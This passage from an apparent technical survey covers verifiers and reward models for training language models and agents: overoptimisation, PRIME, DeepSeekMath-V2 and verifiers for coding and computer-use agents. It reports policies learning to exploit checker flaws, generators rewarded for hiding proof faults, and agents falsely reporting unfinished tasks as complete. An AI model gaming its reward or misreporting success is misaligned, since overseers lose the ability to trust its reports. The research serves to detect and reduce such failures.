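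The damage is much worse if some wrong answers score higher than correct ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers has a flaw that makes it score one point higher than the correct answers, which again make up half the total. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio of flawed to correct answers will be $0.002\times e^{10}$, or about 44 to 1. A test on a few hundred of the starting policy's answers could easily miss this flaw.

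### Early evidence

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw this problem in games and simulated robot tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour, and normally collected new comparisons throughout training. In an ablation where they collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies.

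In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, which stayed fixed. The policy's score from the smaller model kept rising, but its gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

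For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\ln d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the experiment. Setting the derivative, $\alpha-\gamma\ln d-\gamma$, to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$. Larger reward models and more training labels both gave higher peaks. But a developer without a gold score can't see where the peak is, which is one reason to collect new labels as the policy moves.

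Meta routinely retrained its reward models on its latest model's answers while developing Llama 2, a family of chat models it released in 2023. People compared pairs of answers in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning, the team collected comparisons of answers from the latest model. Meta's researchers warned that a reward model can quickly become less accurate if it isn't trained on the new model's answers. This was a working practice, not a controlled test of fresh data against old.

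### Errors that a policy can learn to make

Some verifier errors do little harm in training because the policy can't learn to produce them. If a verifier with acceptance rate $a$ and detection rate $d$ makes its mistakes at random, the average reward for correct answers exceeds the average for wrong ones by

$$J=a+d-1.$$

*Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 survey of verifier errors, explains that $J$ scales the learning signal. At an acceptance rate of 0.9, $J$ would be 0.58 with a detection rate of 0.68, but only 0.07 with the rate of 0.17 that Zhou and colleagues measured for a stronger generator. The policy would then learn about an eighth as fast, but still in the right direction. In one experiment the survey covers, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final math test score only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

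Real verifiers make systematic mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, so they could count the wrong answers it accepted at every step of training. One version accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps, it accepted almost every wrong answer the policy gave. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, and the policy stopped improving.

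Two other versions of the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With one word, the policy kept reasoning mostly correctly but levelled off at a lower accuracy than with a perfect checker. With the other, the policy picked up a habit that replaced the calculation. By the end of training, 0.6% of its answers were right, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect checker, according to the survey.

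The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, accuracy collapsed with a checker that was lenient on only one side of the right answer, but only plateaued with one that was equally lenient on both sides, even though the two-sided checker accepted strictly more wrong answers.

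### An updated verifier compared with a fixed one

The errors in those experiments were artificial. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead studied a learned verifier in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Their method, PRIME, trains a process reward model alongside the policy on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

Labelling every step during training would cost too much, so PRIME relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). A model trained only on whole-answer labels can also score the parts of an answer if its reward is a log ratio of two language models' probabilities. The reward for the $t$-th token is

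$$r(w_t)=\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\phi(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_t\mid w_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\kappa$ is a constant. Adding up the token rewards gives the score for the whole answer. Training raises this score for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones, which also changes the scores of individual tokens.

In each round, the policy writes four answers to each problem and the program checks them. The reward model trains on those answers and labels, so its negative examples are always on-policy. The policy then trains on both the token rewards and the program's labels.

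For the controlled comparison, Cui and colleagues first trained a reward model on 500,000 answers by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They then used it in two policy training runs, updating it during one and leaving it fixed during the other. To measure its accuracy, they paired correct and wrong answers by the policy and checked whether the reward model scored the correct one higher. The fixed reward model's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated one became more accurate. The policy trained with the updated model also performed better.

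The fixed model may have declined because the policy's answers became harder to judge or because they became less like the answers the model was trained on. Difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, because the updated model's accuracy rose while its own policy was improving. This comparison is limited, though, because each reward model judged a different policy's answers and the updated one also had more training data.

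Researchers could separate these effects by saving copies of the policy and the reward model at several points in training, then testing every copy of the reward model on answers by every copy of the policy. To control for the amount of data, they could also keep training one reward model on an equal number of new answers by the original Llama and Qwen models.

Cui and colleagues also tried starting the reward model as a copy of the initial policy, without training it on the 500,000 examples. This version initially gave every token a reward of zero, yet it produced a much better policy. The researchers suggest that it helps to start the policy and the reward model from the same model. But the other reward model had also started from that model, so the difference must come from its extra training on other models' answers, which seems to have done more harm than good.

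The updates took 151 of the 680 seconds in each training step, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward as a method that used only the program's check. The reward model didn't have to be large. With a policy of 7 billion parameters, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion led to average test scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8. The policy did about equally well whether the reward model scored each batch before or after training on it, so a delay of one step seems harmless.

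*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports overoptimisation against a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts at a task. The agent's process reward kept rising after its success rate began to fall. The paper suggests that the agent may have drifted too far from the reward model's training data, or that there may have been too little of that data. Retraining on new outputs addresses both problems, so an improvement after retraining doesn't show which one was responsible.

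### DeepSeekMath-V2

PRIME depends on a program that can check the final answer, but no such program exists for proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a proof verifier and kept improving it as the proof-writing model got better.

They began with 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample. A complete, rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then predict the score. If the experts gave a proof score $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was

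$$1-|s'-s|,$$

as long as its answer followed the required format.

Under this reward, the verifier can earn the full reward on a wrong proof by predicting 0 and inventing a fault. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second model on those scores to check whether the faults were real and justified the predicted score. The researchers call this meta-verification. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's score.

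The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting proof scores. However, the second model supplied both the reward and these quality scores, so some of the gain could be overoptimisation.

Next, the team trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. In the correct format, its reward was

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

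where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verification score for the assessment. If the verifier gives a flawed proof 0, the generator earns 0.24 for fully admitting the flaw and nothing for calling the proof perfect. But if the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, the generator earns 1 for calling it perfect and at most 0.76 for admitting that it fails. The incentive to be honest is therefore only as good as the verifier.

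As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with faults that the verifier could miss in a single attempt. Those proofs were useful training examples, but experts needed more and more time to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the work in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the system runs several meta-verification checks, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them agree with it.
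3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score reported, the proof receives that score. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the proof receives a 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

Repeated checking can turn a weak verifier into a much better labeller. If a verifier has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular flaw on each independent attempt, it will miss that flaw in all of 16 attempts less than 3% of the time. But if it always misses a flaw, the system will label the proof as correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept that flaw. Occasional expert checks are therefore still useful, especially on proofs that pass every automatic check.

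The final system searched for a proof that passed 64 checks in a row, and mathematicians then marked its best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the generator usually identified real faults in its proofs for the others.

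These results show that a verifier can remain useful after a strong generator has trained against it, at least on competition problems. Measuring how much the retraining contributed would require a comparison with a generator trained against the first verifier throughout.

### Solutions from throughout training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier on the errors a solver made at every stage of its training. They trained the solver by reinforcement learning with an answer key and recorded its solutions along the way. A small language model then compared each recorded solution with a reference solution and wrote a critique. The researchers kept a critique only if its verdict matched the answer key.

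The verifier first learned to imitate these critiques and then trained by reinforcement learning. Wrong solutions outnumbered right ones in the data, and without rebalancing, the verifier learned to reject everything. The researchers therefore used equal numbers of each. They also kept only problems that the solver got right less than 60% of the time, to give more weight to correct answers in the minority.

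At test time, the solver generated 16 solutions to each problem. Most of the methods below then used a verifier's scores to help choose the final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly across five sets.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter solver | 7-billion-parameter solver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Math-Shepherd's verifier | 55.8% | 62.0% |
| Skywork's verifier | 57.3% | 62.3% |
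| Yang and colleagues' verifier, imitation only | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Yang and colleagues' verifier, full training | 58.2% | 63.0% |

The full method did best with both solvers, though it beat Skywork's verifier by less than a point each time. With the smaller solver, a verifier trained to imitate critiques of the solver's own errors did no better than a majority vote, so those errors were not enough by themselves. The verifiers also differ in their training methods, so we can't tell from the table how much the recorded errors helped.

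Unlike PRIME's reward model, this verifier never supplied the solver's reward, so the solver had no opportunity to learn which errors the verifier would accept. The experiment therefore supports training a verifier on a policy's recorded errors if the verifier will later choose among that policy's answers. It doesn't test whether the verifier would remain reliable if the policy were optimised against it.

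### Verifiers that share the policy's base model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's origin matters when a policy trains on its scores. The study used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. The reward models score general quality, including factual accuracy and mathematics, so they are not purely verifiers of correctness.

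The policy began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. With reward models also built from Tulu and trained on similar prompts, it reached about 60. This held for all but the weakest reward models, so their exact scores on the *RewardBench 2* benchmark made little difference. But when the reward model was built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, the policy scored much lower, and even reward models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve it. Training the reward model on different prompts also lowered the policy's score, but by less.

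Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. They differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small difference in origin caused trouble.

Benchmark scores predicted performance much better when reward models only had to choose among finished answers. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from sets of 16. A reward model can therefore rank a fixed policy's answers well and still be a poor training signal for the same policy.

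These results seem to conflict with *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which found the largest gains with verifiers from a different model family. But those verifiers were prompted models that filtered finished answers, and the policy did not learn from their verdicts. It may be better to train with a verifier that shares the policy's base model and check the final answers with one that doesn't, but neither experiment tested that combination. Average test scores also can't show whether a shared base model helps a verifier catch more errors or just gives the policy more useful scores.

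### A guarantee for changing inputs

The earlier guarantee from learning theory assumed that solutions always come from the same distribution. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues drop that assumption. In each round, the verifier receives a problem and a solution, which may depend on all earlier rounds. It names the first wrong step or accepts the whole solution, then learns the right answer and updates.

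The theory makes three main assumptions. The problem and the preceding steps must be enough to judge each step. Some verifier in the class considered must judge every step correctly. After each round, an expert or an equivalent source of labels must reveal the first wrong step.

Under these assumptions, Balcan and colleagues determine the lowest limit on total mistakes that a verifier can guarantee, however the solutions are chosen. The guarantee treats the two kinds of mistake separately. A developer sets how many wrong steps the verifier may accept over its lifetime, and the theory gives the lowest possible limit on total mistakes under that constraint.

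This limit can matter a lot. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 rules of inference is invalid, and the verifier has no information about which one. If it may never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each rule the first time it appears, which can lead to 999 wrong rejections. If it may accept one wrong step, it can accept every rule until the expert points out the invalid one, and make no other mistakes.

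Balcan and colleagues also prove that, with the same number of examples, a verifier that only observes a generator working with an expert can accept wrong steps at a much higher rate than one that trains on solutions shaped by its own decisions. The ratio of the two rates can grow in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a class of verifiers is.

The proof uses a chain of events that could also happen in practice. The learned verifier wrongly rejects a good step, so the generator tries another approach, which contains an error. The expert would have accepted the original step, so the expert's data includes almost no examples of this error. A verifier trained on its own interactions would learn from examples of it.

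This supports retraining on current outputs, but the guarantee doesn't directly apply to neural networks. A particular network may not be able to judge every step correctly, and ordinary training may not find the right weights. The guarantee also requires correct labels in every round.

### Fresh labels and forgotten errors

Fresh labels are easiest to get when an answer key exists, but that is also when a learned verifier is least necessary. PRIME still benefits from a learned verifier because the verifier can reward parts of an answer, but bad reasoning that reaches the right answer is still labeled correct. For proofs and open-ended work, developers need experts or an automatic process like DeepSeek's to provide the labels.

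Labels from the policy itself are a poor substitute. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the policy's most common answer was treated as correct. The share of rewards that were right fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study the survey covers, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random.

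Verifiers may also need correct labels often. The survey reports that when Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, policies that would have levelled off went on to recover. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded. The faulty checker never improved in those experiments, so a verifier that learned from each correct label might need fewer of them.

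Retraining can also make a verifier worse at catching errors it used to catch. PRIME's reward model trains only on the policy's current answers, so once the policy stops making a certain error, the reward model gets no new examples of it. If the policy later returns to that error, the reward model may accept it at first. New labels would eventually correct this during training, but not after training ends, when a developer might use the verifier to check a different model.

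Meta saw a related problem in Llama 2's policy. One version was trained only on samples from the previous round and got worse at writing rhyming poems, so the team brought back good samples from earlier rounds. Verifiers can also be trained on old examples, as they were in the prover-verifier game and in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. If the training set stays the same size, keeping old errors leaves less room for new ones. None of these studies shows how much a verifier forgets without old examples.

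A verifier that learns to catch one set of exploitable errors still misses others. In a study that the survey covers, researchers fine-tuned a language-model judge on weaknesses they had found by searching. This reduced the average number of wrong answers it accepted during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that those errors had caused. A new search still found weaknesses that could be exploited between 9% and 31% of the time.

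As the survey notes, nobody has directly measured whether tests on fixed sets of answers understate how often a policy in training exploits its verifier's errors. Egashira and colleagues counted the errors the verifier accepted at every step, but they had introduced the verifier's weaknesses themselves. Cui and colleagues tracked a learned reward model, but they measured how well it ranked pairs of answers, not how many wrong answers it would accept.

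To measure how a verifier's detection rate changes as the policy trains, researchers would need to sample the policy's answers throughout training and label them without using the verifier. They could compare the verifier's detection rate on those answers with its rate on a fixed test set. They would also have to report how often the policy was right, since the detection rate can fall while the policy improves.

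## Verifiers for coding and computer-use agents

An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking on a screen. The record of one attempt, called a run or trajectory, shows what the agent saw, wrote and did at each step, and can be a hundred steps long. A verifier reads the record and judges whether the agent completed the task. Some verifiers judge single actions instead, as process reward models judge single steps of a solution.

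A failed run often ends with the agent reporting success, which *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a false success. In one of its examples, an agent presented a documentary as recently popular, although the screen showed that it dated from 2017.

Sun and colleagues had 27 models judge 1,019 human-labelled agent runs on computers and phones. Every model's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task, accounting for about two-thirds of all wrong verdicts. Hiding the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the models saw changed it by less than half a point. The models relied mostly on the agent's own account, which is the misleading part of a run when the agent wrongly reports success. On 284 especially hard runs, the accuracy of the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7% to 69.7%.

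### The agent's own runs and other models' runs

Many software tasks come with tests, so a program can label a whole run without examining its steps. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,438 such tasks from 11 Python projects and used them to train an agent and a verifier. Both started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent learned from successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then attempted the tasks itself.

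Pan and colleagues trained the verifier on 443 successful off-policy runs by GPT-4o and Claude and 875 successful on-policy runs by the trained agent. They added an equal number of failed runs from each source, for a total of 2,636 runs. They trained it to output "yes" or "no" for whether a run had succeeded, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its score.

For the test, the agent made several attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems from other projects. The verifier then chose one attempt per task.

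| Runs per task | At least one run succeeded | The verifier's choice succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 29.8% |
| 16 | 42.8% | 32.0% |

Pan and colleagues also compared training sets for the verifier, using a fine-tuning method that gave somewhat lower scores. With eight runs per task, the verifier trained on the mixture reached 27%. The one trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, barely above the agent's 20.6% without a verifier. Training only on the agent's own runs improved the score moderately.

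The mixture may have done better partly because it was larger. If each single-source verifier used all the runs of its kind, the off-policy one had 886 examples and the on-policy one had 1,750, compared with 2,636 in the mixture. Differences of this size could matter, since *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could make worse choices as the number of candidates grew.

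The off-policy runs also didn't come from a much stronger agent. GPT-4o wrote 424 of the 491 successful runs that Pan and colleagues collected from other models. It solved about 5% to 8% of the full set of training tasks per attempt, while their own agent solved about 6%. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how familiar the runs were than about weak and strong sources of error.

On-policy runs alone can be enough to train a useful verifier. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues used an agent that followed a more structured procedure and trained its verifier only on the agent's own runs. Choosing among eight attempts with this verifier raised the success rate from 19.7% to 26.3% on 300 tasks.

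### Mixtures for a verifier used in training

Shum and colleagues wanted a verifier that could both choose among finished runs and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Two of their early verifiers chose almost equally well, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the researchers used each one as the reward, one agent improved steadily and the other's training collapsed. To choose well, a verifier only has to give its highest score to a successful run, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the runs.

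The researchers therefore added two measures. AUC is the chance that a verifier scores a random successful run above a random failed one. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates. If 100 runs each score 0.9, about 90 of them should be successes.

They then trained verifiers on runs by the agent itself, by Claude Sonnet 4, or by both. The table shows the results for two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The last column gives the success rate when the verifier chose among 32 runs per task on SWE-bench Verified.

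| Agent | Source of training runs | AUC | Calibration error | Chosen run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Flash | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Flash | Claude | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Flash | Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Max | Max | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Max | Claude | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Max | Both | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

The mixture raised AUC by about 0.02 for both agents. Claude's runs were almost as useful as the agent's own, so the large disadvantage of off-policy runs in SWE-Gym did not reappear. The success rates differ by at most seven tasks out of 500, which is too little to rank the sources.

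For Max, the mixture had the highest AUC but the lowest success rate. Chance could explain this, but the two measures also depend on different skills. AUC pools runs from all 500 tasks, so a verifier can raise its AUC by recognising which tasks are easy. Recognising easy tasks doesn't help the verifier choose between two attempts at the same task.

Shum and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with their final verifier, which had learned from a mixture of agents and task collections. A run that passed the tests earned 1 plus the verifier's score, and a finished run that failed them earned only the score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a failed run could never earn more than a successful one. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on the tests alone solved 51.8%. This doesn't directly show that a mixture makes a better reward, because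 Shum and colleagues did not train an agent with each of their verifiers.

A bad verifier hurt the agent much more than a good one helped. On a set of problems in several programming languages, an agent trained only on the final verifier's scores solved 33.0%, while one trained with a poorly calibrated verifier solved 21.0%.

The proportion of failed runs in the training set also affects calibration. Shum and colleagues kept the total number of runs fixed and changed the mix from two successes per failure to eight failures per success. For Flash, calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. Training mostly on failures probably lowers a verifier's scores too much, even when it still ranks the runs well.

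Shum and colleagues also tested the SWE-Gym verifier on the newer agents. When it chose among 32 runs by Max, the success rate was 65.4%, lower than the 67.0% Max achieved with a single run. This may be because the errors in its training set were out of date, but the length of the runs is at least as likely a cause. Pan and colleagues had trained it on runs of up to 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited their own verifier to that length, only 12.5% of the runs in their test fit within it, and the success rate was 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, the success rate was 74.4%.

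### Planted and natural errors in single actions

Tests label whole runs, so they don't show which action caused a failure. A failed run may consist mostly of sensible actions, and a successful one may include several wrong clicks. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore planted errors to train a critic for agents that use computers and phones. The critic uses the task, the earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action to decide whether the agent should go ahead.

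The planting program starts from correct actions in recorded runs and makes four kinds of error:

- **Missing a change on the screen:** the agent types before clicking on the text field, or repeats a click that has already worked.
- **Failing to recover:** the agent reaches the wrong screen and does something other than go back.
- **Stopping at the wrong time:** the agent declares an unfinished task complete or continues after finishing.
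- **Choosing the wrong target:** the agent clicks on a different button or field.

To test the planted errors as training data, the researchers trained two critics on the same 50,000 correct actions. One also learned from 50,000 planted errors, and the other from 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. They then tested both critics on 738 human-labelled actions proposed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model both critics started from.

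Wu, Xie and colleagues report accuracy and an F1 score, which together determine how many actions of each kind a critic judged correctly. For $N$ actions, accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$, the number of correct actions it accepted is

$$\frac{F\,N(1-A)}{2(1-F)},$$

assuming that the F1 score treats correct actions as the positive class, as is usual. The rest of its right verdicts are wrong actions it rejected. The last two columns below come from this formula.

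| Critic | Accuracy | F1 | Correct actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.3% | 66.2 | 302 | 128 |
| Trained on errors identified by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.3 | 339 | 70 |
| Trained on planted errors | 60.0% | 69.4 | 334 | 109 |

Training on planted errors worked better than training on errors GPT-4o identified, and almost all of the difference was in detection. But both kinds of training made the critic more lenient, and it rejected fewer wrong actions than the untrained model. The critic trained on planted errors gave only 13 more correct verdicts than the untrained model, which could be noise.

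Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's error labels were very noisy, meaning that many of the actions it flagged were not really wrong. This is plausible, since GPT-4o judged only 62.2% of the test actions correctly. The planted errors, like CriticGPT's inserted bugs, have more reliable labels.

The experiment changed both the source of the errors and the quality of their labels, so it can't show which source is better when the labels are equally good.

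The training method also had a large effect on detection. After supervised training on the full dataset, which has about 150,000 planted errors, the critic rejected 125 of the wrong test actions by the same calculation. Reinforcement learning on the same dataset raised this to 186, while the number of correct actions accepted fell from 341 to 316. Since both stages used the same planted errors, unrealistic examples can't be the only reason the critic caught so few errors after the first stage.

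When the finished critic could send an agent's proposed action back for another try, the agent's success rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. Using GPT-4o as the critic tended to make the agent worse.

### Training on false successes

Sun and colleagues trained their verifier, OS-Shepherd, on natural failures and tried to solve the labelling problem by filtering. They gathered runs by agents from several model families and had several strong models judge each one. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and the strongest judges did not dissent. About 85% of the runs passed, and these supplied roughly 97,000 training examples, each with a written explanation from one of the judges.

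As with DeepSeek's automatic labelling, a failure that every judge misses enters the training set as a success. This is probably uncommon here, because at least one judge in the pool was correct in about 99% of cases on the human-labelled benchmark. The filter also removes runs where the judges disagree, which probably include many of the subtler failures.

The first stage of training taught the verifier to imitate the judges' explanations and verdicts. Sun and colleagues then looked for runs that the verifier judged wrongly in its normal mode but sometimes judged correctly when they sampled several answers. They collected about 3,100 runs for the second stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward the verifier for correct verdicts. Most of these runs were false successes that the verifier had accepted, and the rest included some ordinary successes to keep it from rejecting everything.

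About 1,000 of the false successes used in the second stage came from an existing dataset of phone tasks, for which a strong agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been deliberately paired with the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL.

The second stage raised accuracy from about 70% to 77% on about 200 held-out runs from the same collection of difficult cases. Sun and colleagues also used these runs to choose the best version of the verifier, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. They report that the second stage barely changed the verifier's overall ability to separate successes from failures. The verifier caught more failures but accepted fewer successes.

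The table shows the combined effect of both stages on the 9-billion-parameter version.

| Test and measure | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, detection rate | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| All runs, acceptance rate | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Hard runs, detection rate | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Hard runs, acceptance rate | 97.7% | 66.3% |

On the full benchmark, a verdict of "success" multiplied the odds that a run had really succeeded by about 2.5 before training and 6.2 afterwards. On the hard runs, the factor rose only from 1.1 to 1.6. The trained verifier is much less lenient, but its approval still does little to distinguish a real success from a convincing false one.

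A stricter cutoff might have achieved much of what the second stage did. Sun and colleagues could test this by raising the first-stage verifier's cutoff until it accepted the same share of successes as the final one, then comparing detection rates. If the rates matched, training on the extra false successes would have made the verifier stricter without helping it recognise errors it previously couldn't. Greater strictness could still be useful in a verifier that supplies a reward.

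### Three sources of error in one benchmark

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which combines natural and planted errors. It contains 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that use software tools, and the verifier has to pick the better run in each pair. About 70% of the runs are natural. A language model made small edits to another 22%, and fixed rules altered the remaining 8%.

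The small edits change only what the agent writes, not its tool calls or their results. For example, an edited run might follow a budget that the user has since changed. The rules can also add a pointless tool call or repeat one that has just failed.

Qwen-Plus, the best verifier tested, chose correctly 70.0% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues break the results down by type of task, difficulty and length, but not by the source of the errors, so we can't tell from their scores whether verifiers more often miss natural errors, small edits or rule-based changes.

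They do describe the kinds of error that verifiers missed:

- **Outdated instructions:** verifiers favoured a run that completed the original plan after the user had changed the request.
- **Needless tool use:** they preferred runs with unnecessary tool calls to runs that answered directly.
- **Blind retries:** they gave credit for repeating a failed call without changing anything.
- **Late safety violations:** they overlooked a harmful action if it followed many helpful ones.

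The small edits leave the tool calls unchanged, so they can't add needless calls or blind retries. Those errors must come from natural runs or the rules. Outdated instructions could come from any of the three sources, so the list only partly identifies where the errors come from.

The labels may also leave out some of the subtlest errors. Language models scored the runs, and Wang and colleagues discarded pairs that remained ambiguous after a second review. They then kept only pairs where a separate direct comparison gave the same preference. Two people who checked a sample agreed well with each other, but less often on complex planning than on safety.

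A fair breakdown of accuracy by source would need to compare pairs of similar length from the same type of task. The small edits start from high-scoring runs, so they may produce closer pairs than natural failures do. Length matters even more, since accuracy dropped sharply on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, where several verifiers did worse than guessing.
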